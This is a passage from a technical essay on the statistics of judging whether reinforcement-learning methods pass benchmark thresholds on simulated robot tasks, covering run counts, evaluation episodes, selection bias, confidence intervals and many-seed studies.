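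Salimans and colleagues' threshold of 6000 dates from 2017, a year before MuJoCo 2.0 came out, so the contact-force fault in later releases of mujoco-py cannot have affected it. Their 6000 most likely included a working contact cost. Version 5 is closer to those conditions than version 4, on which 6000 was slightly easier to reach, though the change to the body means version 5 still differs from the 2017 task. The choice of version hardly matters for a policy that scores 9000, but it may decide whether one that scores 6050 counts as a success.

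The PyBullet score of 3500 has a similar weakness, because it may date from before Roboschool raised its penalty for stuck joints. At the later weight of 0.2, a single joint that stays at its limit for a whole episode lowers the score by 200 points. The robot has to move 0.2 metres per second faster to make up for that.

Papers can avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting how far the robot walked. The software for version 5 gives the robot's position and every part of the reward at each step, so researchers can record the distance as easily as the score. In records from earlier versions, the entry for the torque penalty sometimes left out the penalty's weight and sometimes contained the contact penalty instead, so anyone who uses those records to split an old score into its parts may get the wrong answer.

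## What statistics says about a pass

Chance affects both training and testing, so two researchers who run the same experiment may disagree about whether the task is solved. A verdict of "solved" is therefore an estimate, and statistics can show how often it will be wrong for a given number of runs and evaluation episodes.

### When the mean and the median disagree

Whether a method passes can depend on whether its runs are summarized by the median or the mean. As an invented example, suppose a researcher trains methods A and B ten times each on the PyBullet Humanoid, where the usual threshold is 3500. In six runs, method A learns to walk and scores 4200, and in the other four it falls early and scores 500. It passes on its median of 4200 but fails on its mean, which is (6 × 4200 + 4 × 500) / 10 = 2720. Method B scores 3400 in six runs and 6000 in four, so it fails on its median of 3400 but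 passes on its mean of 4440.

The median suits a researcher who plans to train once and wants to know whether that run is more likely than not to pass. It does not reflect how bad the failures are, so method A's median would still be 4200 if its four failed runs had scored 3400 instead of 500. The mean suits someone who trains many policies and cares about their total reward. A high score can make up for a low one, so method B passes by the mean even though most of its runs miss the threshold.

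The mean may also be far from every run's score, as it was for method A, where no run scored near 2720. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with a method called DQN, trained 1000 times on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The mean score was about −425, but most runs scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250.

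Walking tasks are likely to produce two clusters of scores. A policy that has learned to stand usually falls when it first tries to walk, and so loses its alive bonus. One run may therefore end up with a policy that stands still. Another may happen to find a stable step early, after which every extra metre raises its return and it improves quickly. When training stops, most runs are either well past this point or stuck before it. This explanation is an inference from the reward formulas, but there is direct evidence that run scores often have irregular distributions.

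Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC and another widely used method, PPO, 100 times each on 59 control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, so the scores reflect learning speed as well as the final policy. Some sets of scores formed a bell curve, some were lopsided, and some fell into two clusters. Only about 32% of the sets showed no significant departure from a bell curve on a standard test. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored near 0.

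Papers often report the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean. On the pendulum task, that range left out the failed runs. Method A's standard deviation is about 1910, so its range runs from about 810 to 4630. This also excludes all four failures, and it extends above the best run.

Two clusters also make the median unstable. Tanaka and Mahmood give the standard error, or typical error, of an estimated percentile, which for the median of *n* runs is

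standard error = 0.5 / (√*n* × density of scores at the median)

When scores form two clusters of similar size, the median lies in or near the gap between them. The density there is close to zero, so the median's error becomes very large. If method A had five successes and five failures instead of six and four, its median would drop from 4200 to 2350. With one more failure, it would be 500.

### How many runs a verdict needs

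For an odd number of runs, the median reaches the threshold exactly when more than half of the runs do. If each run passes with probability *p*, the chance that the median of *n* runs passes is

P(median passes) = sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose 40% of a method's runs pass, so its true median is below the threshold. With three runs, the median passes if two or three of them do, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. The table gives the chance for other pass rates and numbers of runs.

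| True pass rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

Five runs are usually enough to distinguish a method that nearly always passes from one that nearly always fails, but they provide little information about a method whose pass rate is near 50%. If a method passes in only 40% of runs, the median of five runs will still pass about one time in three, and the median of 21 runs will pass 17% of the time.

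A perfect record over a few runs leaves the true pass rate uncertain. If ten out of ten runs pass, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 69% to 100%. The lower limit is 69% because a method with that pass rate would pass all ten runs about one time in 40. If three out of three runs pass, the lower limit is 29%.

Rare failures are easy to miss for the same reason. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, where about 5% of runs scored very badly. A sample of ten runs contains no such failure about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Their own sample of ten contained none, so it overstated the average score and understated the variation. About 20 runs were enough to show the variation, and 30 to estimate the average well. A researcher needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

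Trying many versions of a method makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a researcher tests ten settings with three runs each, and calls the task solved if the median score passes for any setting. If every run has a 20% chance of passing, whatever the setting, each setting has about a 10% chance of a passing median, but the chance that at least one setting passes is about 67%. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias, and note that a researcher can raise the reported score just by testing more settings.

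Choosing among runs has a similar effect. Patterson and colleagues trained 30 runs to reproduce published results for SAC on HalfCheetah, and found more variation than the original paper, which used five. When they kept only the best five of the 30, their results came closer to the published ones. They did this only to investigate the difference and called it bad practice. Agarwal and colleagues argue that researchers who report the best of *N* runs are testing the method "train *N* times and keep the best", and have to repeat that whole procedure several times to measure it. They make this point in reply to a common defence of the practice, which is that an engineer could also train several times and keep the best policy.

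### How far a score must be from the threshold

The number of runs also depends on how close the method comes to the threshold. To show that a method's mean differs from a fixed threshold, a researcher needs roughly

runs = 7.85 × (standard deviation of run scores / distance from the threshold)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The formula assumes that the mean follows roughly a bell curve across repeated experiments. Halving the distance between the true mean and the threshold quadruples the number of runs needed. If run scores have a standard deviation of 1000 and the threshold is 3500, a method with a true mean of 4300 needs 13 runs, one with 3900 needs 50, and one with 3700 needs 197.

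Comparing two methods takes twice as many runs for each method, because both means are uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies this version of the formula to scores with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Confirming a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

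With too few training runs, a comparison can show a difference between methods where none exists. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one method ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and divided the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the two groups' learning curves was statistically significant, even though the method was the same. Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers that reported only the best of several runs.

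In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah. Both groups came from the same program, yet two different tests found a significant difference between them. To measure how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single method. With five runs in each group, one of their tests found a false difference about 10% of the time, although they had set its false-positive rate to 5%.

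Small experiments miss real differences too. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a method, which had mean scores of 3523 and 4905 over five runs each. They calculated that five runs per version would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, while ten would miss it 19% of the time. They then ran each version ten times and found a clear difference.

The formula depends on the standard deviation, which a handful of runs tends to underestimate. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, a researcher who underestimates it by 40% after a five-run trial would plan 7 runs when the experiment needs 17. They recommend estimating it from at least 20 trial runs, then using more runs in the experiment than the formula suggests.

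*CRAX* (2026), which introduces simulated tasks for methods that must respect safety limits, measures how uncertainty shrinks as researchers add runs. It trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With five runs, a mean of 4200 would have an interval of about 3280 to 5120, so it would not establish a pass at 3500. On two tasks, the first three runs were by chance so close together that their interval was narrower than the one from all 20. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30% with 20 runs, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

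### Too few evaluation episodes

Testing a policy for only a few episodes adds an error of its own:

standard error of a run score = standard deviation of returns / √(number of episodes)

Suppose a policy for the MuJoCo Humanoid has a true average return of 5400, below the threshold of 6000, and a standard deviation of 1200 between episodes. The standard error of its measured average is 300 with 16 episodes and 120 with 100. The threshold is two standard errors above the true average in the first case and five in the second, so a single 16-episode test would wrongly pass the policy about 2% of the time, and a 100-episode test almost never would.

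The risk grows when a researcher tests the policy many times and reports the best result. Suppose training has levelled off and the researcher tests 100 checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), each with a true average of 5400. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 6150 with 16 episodes per checkpoint and 5700 with 100 episodes. The chance that at least one checkpoint reaches 6000 is 90% with 16 episodes and about one in 35,000 with 100 episodes.

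The size of the error also depends on why the returns vary. A policy that scores 5800 in nine episodes out of ten and falls in the tenth, scoring 1800, also has an average of 5400 and a standard deviation of 1200. With 16 episodes per test, its best checkpoint would score 5800, because at least one of the 100 tests would almost certainly include no falls. With 100 episodes per test, its best checkpoint would score about 5670. The score could never reach 6000, because no single episode does. Choosing the best checkpoint still overstates how good the policy is, because the chosen test includes fewer falls than usual.

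Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the best of several scores had inflated published results on Atari games. The CURL paper reported its method's highest score from ten tests during training, which made CURL look better than an older method, DER. When Agarwal's team scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL. Another paper reported the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal's team imitated this by giving DER a setting that did nothing and picking the best of eight identical versions. This reproduced much of the newer method's claimed advantage without any real improvement to DER.

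Noisy tests also shorten the measured time to threshold. Suppose a policy's true average starts at 5000 and rises by 20 points per checkpoint, so it reaches 6000 at checkpoint 50. The researcher records the first checkpoint that scores at least 6000. Any earlier test can pass by luck, and the researcher stops at the first pass, so the recorded time tends to be too early. With the same standard deviation of 1200, half of all experiments would record a pass by the third test if they use one episode per test, by checkpoint 30 if they use 16, and by checkpoint 45 if they use 100. A policy whose true average levels off at 5400 would never reach the threshold, yet with 16 episodes per test it would probably still receive a time to threshold.

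The number of tests matters as well as their length. If one researcher tests a policy every 10,000 steps and another every 100,000 steps, the first has ten times as many chances of a lucky pass, and the first researcher's method may seem to learn faster for that reason alone.

### More episodes do not replace more runs

Evaluation episodes and runs reduce different errors. If a researcher trains *n* runs and tests each for *m* episodes, the standard error of the mean score is

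√(*R*² / *n* + *E*² / (*n* × *m*))

where *R* is the standard deviation between the true averages of different runs and *E* is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Take *R* as 1000 and *E* as 1200. Five runs with 16 episodes each give a standard error of about 467. Raising the number of episodes to 100 lowers it only to 450, while keeping 16 episodes and training ten runs lowers it to 330.

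*How Much, Then Where* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, warns against counting test items as independent results when the items share a trained model. It therefore treats the training run as the main unit when calculating uncertainty. It also notes that with only three runs, as in its own experiments, the interval is approximate.

*RE-0* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by model-written code, reports that on a task called spill, the trained model succeeded in 50 of 50 test episodes, compared with 34 before training. The same model then succeeded in 49 of 50 new episodes, so the first result was not due to a lucky set of episodes. But when the training was repeated with two new seeds, each resulting model succeeded in 33 of 50 episodes, about the same as without training.

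### Better ways to report a pass

A pass rate with a confidence interval shows directly how reliable a method is. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of runs. If a share *s* of *n* runs passes, it extends from the lower to the upper value of

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval

Method A passed in six runs out of ten, which gives an interval of 31% to 83% for the pass rate, so the researcher cannot say whether most runs would pass. The mean is also inconclusive, because its 95% interval, by the usual formula for small samples, is about 1350 to 4090, which includes the threshold. Sixty passes out of 100 would narrow the interval for the pass rate to between 50% and 69%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for 50 runs, where even 50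 passes give a lower limit of 92.9%.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate intervals for the mean. One popular method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new sets of runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and records how much the mean changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the bootstrap as often more robust because scores are frequently lopsided. Patterson and colleagues use it by default, but Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 20 runs, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it needs at least 20 to 30 runs on a single task.

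The advice depends on the number of runs. The bootstrap only resamples scores the researcher already has, so if all five runs pass, every resample will pass too, and the interval for the pass rate will be 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same five runs is 57% to 100%. With 30 or more runs, a common type of failure has probably appeared at least once, and the bootstrap becomes more useful. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which works with fewer runs but assumes roughly bell-shaped scores.

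Pass rates discard information because a run that scores 3490 counts the same as one that scores 500. Researchers can avoid this by publishing every run's score, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, so that readers can apply any threshold or summary they like.

To correct for choosing the best checkpoint, researchers can test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes and report only the new score. In the invented Humanoid example, a checkpoint that scored 6150 in its first 16 episodes would score about 5400 in 100 new ones and fail. The same approach works for settings. Patterson and colleagues describe choosing the best settings with one group of seeds, then measuring them with a new and usually larger group. This gives a fair score for the chosen settings, even if better ones exist.

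Researchers can also decide in advance which checkpoints count. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports each run's final score as an average over its last few checkpoints. When measuring time to threshold, researchers can require two passing scores in a row. For the example policy that levels off at 5400, this would reduce the chance of a false pass over 100 tests from 90% to about 5%.

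### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, is the average of the run scores left after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the calculation for nine runs as dropping the best two and the worst two and averaging the middle five. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for results across many tasks because a few extreme scores have little effect on it and it varies less than the median from one experiment to another.

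It is less suitable for deciding whether a method solved one task. The table compares methods A and B with an invented method C, in which eight runs score 4200 and two score 500.

| Method | Median | Mean | Interquartile mean | Runs that reach 3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: six at 4200, four at 500 | 4200 | 2720 | 2967 | 60% |
| B: six at 3400, four at 6000 | 3400 | 4440 | 4267 | 40% |
| C: eight at 4200, two at 500 | 4200 | 3460 | 4200 | 80% |

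For method C, the interquartile mean drops both failed runs, so the result is the same as if every run had succeeded. Patterson and colleagues saw serious failures in a small share of DQN runs in nearly every task they tried. In a moon-landing task, some policies flew away. They argue that dropping such runs hides a weakness of the method. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across a set of tasks, where some tasks are so easy or so hard that they would distort an average.

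### The performance profile

A performance profile avoids choosing a single summary or threshold. It is a curve that gives, for every possible score, the share of runs that score higher:

profile at score *t* = (number of runs that score above *t*) / (number of runs)

The pass rate is the height of this curve at the solving threshold. Method A's profile is 100% for scores below 500, 60% from there to 4200, and zero beyond. Method B's is 100% up to 3400 and then 40% up to 6000. At a threshold of 3500, method A leads by 60% to 40%, but method B leads by 100% to 60% at 3000 and by 40% to zero at 5000. Reporting only the pass rates at 3500 would favour method A, but lowering the threshold to just below 3400 would reverse the ranking.

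Readers can also get the median and mean from the profile. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve, which is 500 × 1 + 3700 × 0.6 = 2720 for method A and 3400 × 1 + 2600 × 0.4 = 4440 for method B.

A profile drawn from a few runs is as uncertain as the pass rates it contains, so Agarwal and colleagues add a band showing the uncertainty at each score. They designed the profiles mainly to compare methods across many tasks, after putting the scores on a common scale, but suggest that researchers can also use them for a single task.

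Tanaka and Mahmood object that drawing a separate profile for each task becomes unwieldy, since their two methods on 59 tasks would have required more than a hundred curves. They propose instead reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the run scores, divided by the range of possible scores on the task. This gives one number per method and task, and for method A the range would include both the runs that walked and the runs that fell. The measure requires enough runs to estimate the two percentiles, and it does not show how many runs reached a given score. A researcher claiming that a method solved one particular task needs to draw only one curve per method.

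## Experiments repeated over many random seeds

Papers on simulated control still often train each method only a few times. *RLDISCOVER* (October 2026), in which a language model writes new learning methods, uses three runs per task. *ProDVI* (August 2026), which tests a way to choose a neural network's starting values, uses five. A few researchers instead train one method 30 or 100 times, changing only the random seed, to see how often it works. In 2026 Tanaka and Mahmood did this with 100 runs per method on dozens of tasks. Even the most consistent method they tested varied between runs by more than twice the amount they considered reasonable.

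### Three seeds and a hundred

In 2018 Mania and colleagues tested one method on six MuJoCo tasks in a small experiment and a large one. The small experiment used three fixed, randomly chosen seeds, and the papers they compared their results with had used three to six. For each task they tried a grid of settings with several versions of the method, trained each combination on all three seeds, and kept the one that reached the threshold in the fewest episodes on average.

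The resulting table gives one average per task. On Hopper, the method needed 1973 episodes to reach a reward of 3120, while its best competitor needed 8640. On Ant, it needed 20,800 episodes against 30,000. On Walker2d, it took 24,000 episodes to reach 4390, which was slower than TRPO's 14,250 but slightly faster than the other competitors. On the Humanoid, it was about level with the best published result. A reader would conclude from these averages that the method solves all six tasks, most of them quickly.

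For the large experiment, Mania and colleagues ran the settings they had already chosen on 100 new seeds, again averaging each score over 100 evaluation episodes. On each task except Walker2d, about 70% of the runs succeeded. On Walker2d, about 20% did. They did not give the score that counted as a success, so the threshold behind the 20% may not have been exactly 4390. But if a run on Walker2d succeeds one time in five, three random seeds will all succeed less than 1% of the time. All three seeds in the small experiment evidently succeeded, since the table gives their average time to threshold. The most likely explanation is the tuning, because the settings in the table were the ones that happened to work best on those three seeds.

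The best Walker2d policy that Mania and colleagues found scored 11,389, far above any other result they knew of. That score is the maximum over all settings and the three fixed seeds, so it shows what the method can do on Walker2d but does not reflect the four in five runs that failed.

Some of the failed runs would have reached a high score with more training. The rest had settled into a poor way of moving that small changes to the policy no longer improved. A pass rate therefore depends partly on how long the researcher lets the slow runs train.

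Mania and colleagues also recorded how many minutes each of the 100 Humanoid runs took to reach 6000. The table gives the results for two of the computers they rented.

| Seeds that had reached 6000 | Minutes with 48 processors | Minutes with 18 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10 | 16 |
| 25 of 100 | 13 | 23 |
| 50 of 100 | 21 | 41 |
| 75 of 100 | 45 | 96 |

The small experiment gave only an average for the same task, 142,600 episodes. In the hundred runs, some seeds took more than four times as long as others, and at least 75 runs eventually passed. With 75 passes in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 66% to 82%. The interval would be far wider with three passes in three runs.

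The spread also makes it easy to set a speed record by luck. This method's median training time on the 48-processor machine is 21 minutes, but a researcher who trained it three times and reported only the fastest run would report 13 minutes or less more than half the time. Salimans and colleagues' well-known figure of 10 minutes was a median over seven trials on 1440 processors, though Mania and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether those trials had used different seeds.

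### Thirty runs with and without clipping

Two years later Toklu and colleagues trained the MuJoCo Humanoid 30 times for each variant of their method. Like Mania and colleagues, they learned from random changes to a whole policy, but they added an upper limit, called clipping, on how far the policy may move in one update. To test its effect, they compared runs with and without clipping, keeping all other settings equal, and scored each policy over 16 evaluation episodes.

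All 30 runs with clipping passed 6000, while 8 of the 30 runs without clipping stayed below it. The confidence intervals for the two pass rates, 89% to 100% and 56% to 86%, do not overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Of the 30 runs without clipping, 22 passed and 8 failed. Their median score still passes, so a report that gave only medians would have shown both variants solving the task and hidden the failures. A smaller experiment could also have missed them. If the true pass rate without clipping is 22 in 30, every run would pass in about 39% of three-run experiments and about 21% of five-run experiments. Toklu and colleagues reported a larger gap between the variants in the mean than in the median, because some of the unclipped runs did very badly throughout training.

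However, the result depends on the step size, which controls how strongly each new batch of tests changes the policy. Toklu and colleagues used 0.011, which they had picked because the clipped variant learned faster with it. When they trained the unclipped variant at their original, lower value of 0.0075, the badly performing runs disappeared. The clipped variant at 0.011 still reached 6000 with about 17% less training data, but the margin of error was 15 percentage points at 90% confidence. Clipping therefore made the method more tolerant of a large step size. The 30 runs do not support the broader claim that training without clipping fails a quarter of the time.

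### Identical runs, different conclusions

Thirty runs per variant is enough to separate 100% from 73%, but groups of five can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* split ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah, which differed only in their random seeds, into two groups of five. A standard test on the two groups' learning curves gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a gap this large would be very rare between groups from the same method, even though both groups used the same method.

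Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues showed one of them. Their example proves that a false difference can occur, but it doesn't show how often. Colas and colleagues later estimated the rate at about 10%.

Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a fixed number of runs, because tasks and methods differ so much. They suggested a way for researchers to check whether the runs they already have are enough. The researcher multiplies every score by 1.25 to imitate a method that is 25% better, draws many random samples from the original and raised scores, and counts how often a statistical test detects the difference. If it rarely does, the experiment needs more runs. A handful of runs was enough for TRPO on Hopper, where scores varied little between runs, but less stable combinations of method and task needed more.

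In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues studied how using few runs had affected published rankings. They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a paper with that many runs might have reported. The published scores of the five methods came from 5, 10 or 20 runs, and several were far from the typical value. OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the 100 runs suggested that DER may be the better method. They also compared one method's scores with a copy of the same scores raised by a known amount. Using the median across games, they needed about 25 runs to confirm a 25% improvement and about 100 to confirm a 10% improvement.

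Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined nine control methods that earlier papers had compared on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Eight of the nine papers had claimed to beat at least one of the other methods, usually because the mean score was higher. Agarwal and colleagues collected individual runs from the original researchers where they could, resampled the runs 200,000 times, and ranked the methods each time. A clearly better method would have come out ahead in nearly every resample. Most of the methods did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten, and Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were due to chance.

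The control part of this study used only the few runs that each paper had produced, so it can show that the evidence for a ranking was weak but not that two methods are equally good. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argued that when confidence intervals overlap, a proper comparison needs an interval for the difference between the two scores. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, they calculated the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game. The developers of UCB-DrAC had claimed an improvement over an older method, but its chance of beating that method was only 40% to 50%.

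### Many-run studies in 2026

Tanaka and Mahmood applied the hundred-run design to the methods that researchers now use as standard comparisons. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 tasks, and TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 on the 48 tasks from the Control Suite. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 learn to predict the results of their actions and use the predictions to plan. On the 21 tasks that all four methods could learn to some degree, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles across runs averaged 29% of the possible range for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. For comparison, they also trained image classifiers 100 times each, and the variation never exceeded 5%.

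Tanaka and Mahmood left many tasks out of that comparison because a method failed on them altogether. Even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1000 on 17 of the 48 tasks, and PPO's did on 26. Nearly every run fails in the same way on such tasks, so scores vary little, and they excluded the tasks so that uniform failure would not look like reliability.

Tanaka and Mahmood also listed the highest return from any of their experiments on each MuJoCo task, all in version 4. To check the thresholds themselves, we can compare them with these returns, as the table does, using the conventional 6000 for the Humanoid and the registered thresholds for the other tasks.

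| Task | Threshold | Highest return |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6000 | 5787 |
| HalfCheetah | 4800 | 8718 |
| Hopper | 3800 | 3749 |
| Swimmer | 360 | 347 |
| InvertedPendulum | 950 | 1000 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 9100 | 9355 |
| Pusher | 0 | −21 |
| Humanoid | 6000 | 6583 |

On Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, hundreds of runs of two popular methods never reached the threshold, so the pass rate is zero however consistent the runs were. (Pusher's threshold, as explained earlier, is unreachable.) The comparison is somewhat harsh on the methods because the returns come from training, when the policies still act partly at random to explore, and SAC trained for only 1 million steps. But the shortfalls on Hopper and Swimmer are under 4%, so reporting only "0 of 100 runs solved the task" would give a very wrong idea of how close the policies came. The three PPO runs on Hopper in *RLDISCOVER*, its most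 consistent set of scores, also all missed the threshold of 3800, scoring 3575, 3444 and 3557.

Other results in *RLDISCOVER*, by contrast, have a good average but unreliable runs. Its two largest gains with SAC came on tasks from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm exercises, and they were also its two least reliable. On the task of picking up an object and placing it, the new method succeeded with one seed out of three. For another task, the researchers increased the number of seeds to ten. The older method scored −200 every time. The new one also scored −200 in two runs, but scored between −154 and −120 in the other eight, for a mean of −144.9. If a paper had included only three of these ten runs, the mean could have been anything from −185 to −122, and nearly half of the possible trios include neither of the −200 runs.

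Some of the variation between seeds comes from testing. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates this part from the rest on a task where a program navigates small grid maps. The researchers trained a network with a memory 30 times and tested saved copies of each policy to judge whether the run had learned the task. When they retested the same copies with new random numbers for the test episodes, that judgment changed for 8 of the 30 runs, although the average score over all runs only moved from 83.9 to 84.0. Testing noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for this network and 37% for one without a memory. The grid task is very different from robot control, but the procedure would work for any task with a threshold and requires no extra training.

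The *CRAX* study, also from 2026, applies the design to simulated robots, using a version of MuJoCo that simulates thousands of them at the same time on one graphics card. This speed made the trial with 20 seeds practical. The researchers used the trial's confidence intervals to choose ten runs for their main experiments, with 128 evaluation episodes for each final policy. Ten runs are suitable for comparing methods, which is the researchers' aim, but they are few for a claim that a method nearly always succeeds.

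### What stays fixed when only the seed changes

A pass rate of 70% over 100 seeds applies only to the combination of settings, code, reward, training length and task that was tested. Running more seeds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show how often other combinations would pass.

A method's settings can affect its score as much as the choice of method. *CRAX* lowered PPO's limit on how much the policy may change in an update from 0.3 to 0.1. On a task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, this raised the scores of three PPO-based methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS, which had led at the old value. Running a hundred more seeds at 0.3 would only have made FOCOPS's lead look more certain.

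Mania and colleagues also tried to measure sensitivity to settings. They pooled the runs from all the settings in their tuning grid and found success rates similar to those across the 100 seeds, though the median was lower on Ant and the Humanoid. They argued that the choice of settings affected their method about as much as the choice of seed did, so the method was not very sensitive to settings. The test was limited because it used only the three fixed seeds and because the researchers chose the grid themselves, presumably from values they expected to work.

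Implementations that should be equivalent can produce quite different scores. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and five seeds each, and the average returns were 1939, 834 and 205. A hundred runs of any one implementation would have measured its average return precisely without showing how much the implementations differ.

Every run also uses the same reward, so adding seeds doesn't remove a way of scoring well without doing the task. Henderson and colleagues watched videos of Swimmer policies and found that some had learned to curl up and flail, which earns a return of about 130. Mania and colleagues had used a Swimmer threshold of 128.25 to compare their method with that of Salimans and colleagues. A policy that only flails could pass this threshold, so the pass rate could be 100% even if all 100 seeds learned to flail.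 Mania and colleagues' own policies eventually reached returns of up to 365, but the time a policy takes to reach 128.25 doesn't show whether it is swimming or flailing.

The 2018 and 2020 studies also removed the alive bonus from the reward in every training run. Their pass rates are therefore for policies trained without the bonus and then scored with the standard reward.

Training length varies widely between papers. In *ProDVI*, the reference scores for the Humanoid after 1 million steps are 2897 for TD3 and 4958 for SAC, both with enlarged networks. Both are well below the threshold of 6000, and the SAC score is slightly less than a robot could earn by standing still. A million steps is 1000 full-length episodes, whereas Mania and colleagues' method needed an average of 142,600 episodes to reach the threshold. A researcher who trained SAC 100 times for a million steps each might measure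 a pass rate near zero, but might measure a higher one after ten million steps each.

Mania and colleagues had a more general objection, which also applies to their own study. They compared the usual practice to a program searching for the lowest point of a curve using noisy hints. If a researcher fixes the random seed and keeps trying step sizes, one of them will eventually take the program almost straight to the answer. The researcher could then report that the method needs a single step, leaving out all the steps used to find that step size. Reinforcement-learning papers do something similar when they tune on a benchmark and count only the episodes of the final run. Mania and colleagues asked whether the training data used for every tested setting should count too. They also regarded a simulated task as one instance of a problem, which means that a hundred seeds on the Humanoid all test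 the same instance. They recommended tuning on some instances and testing on others.

### Can researchers afford a hundred runs?

The usual objection to calls for more runs is that slow methods need too much computing time. Mania and colleagues partly agreed, writing that their 100-seed experiment was feasible only because their method needed so little computation. Their median Humanoid run took 16 processor-hours, so 100 runs took roughly 1,600. Salimans and colleagues' method needed about 240 processor-hours per run, or 24,000 for 100 runs, and TRPO took about a day to reach a score of 6,000 on the hardware of the time. Toklu and colleagues adjusted the number of runs to the computing time, training 30 per variant on the MuJoCo Humanoid and ten per variant on the PyBullet Humanoid, where a run took about a day on 64 processors.

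In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that larger experiments often need too much computing to be practical. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1000 days on a graphics processor. That is about four days per run, so 100 runs on a single game would take more than a year on one processor.

Simulating robots has since become much faster. The simulator in *CRAX* runs its humanoid task at about 340,000 steps per second on one high-end graphics card, so simulating a run of 500 million steps takes about 25 minutes. A hundred such runs take less than two days, plus the learning method's own computing time. In *CRAX*, SAC runs at about a third of the speed of the PPO-based methods, but even if the hundred runs took three times as long, they would finish in about five days. The researchers estimate that their full set of experiments, which takes two weeks on one card, would take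 close to a year on the most widely used older benchmark of the same kind.

The faster simulation also changes the task. The version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors does not yet support some features of the original, including some types of collision, and *CRAX* has its own rewards. A pass rate on *CRAX* therefore cannot replace one on Gymnasium's Humanoid, and a threshold of 6000 does not apply to both. Simulating thousands of robots at once also suits methods that can use huge amounts of data, so researchers who want methods for real robots, which collect data slowly, often avoid this approach.

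Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks, which came to 11,800 runs before counting any variants. They used the computers of a Canadian national research service and acknowledged that such experiments are hard for others to run. But a paper that claims to have solved one task needs only about a hundredth as many runs. For runs of a million steps on a standard MuJoCo robot, the budget in both *RLDISCOVER* and *ProDVI*, the resources required are no longer a convincing reason to stop at three or five. They remain a good reason for methods that learn from camera images with large networks, for long Atari training, and for physical robots.

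Agarwal and colleagues doubted that more computing power would solve the problem of too few runs. They pointed out that researchers already did too few on 40-year-old video games and simple simulated robots, and that harder benchmarks would use up any added capacity. Papers from 2026 still report three to five runs on the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, about as many as Mania and colleagues found in the literature in 2018.

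## Experiments that change the episode cap or the alive bonus

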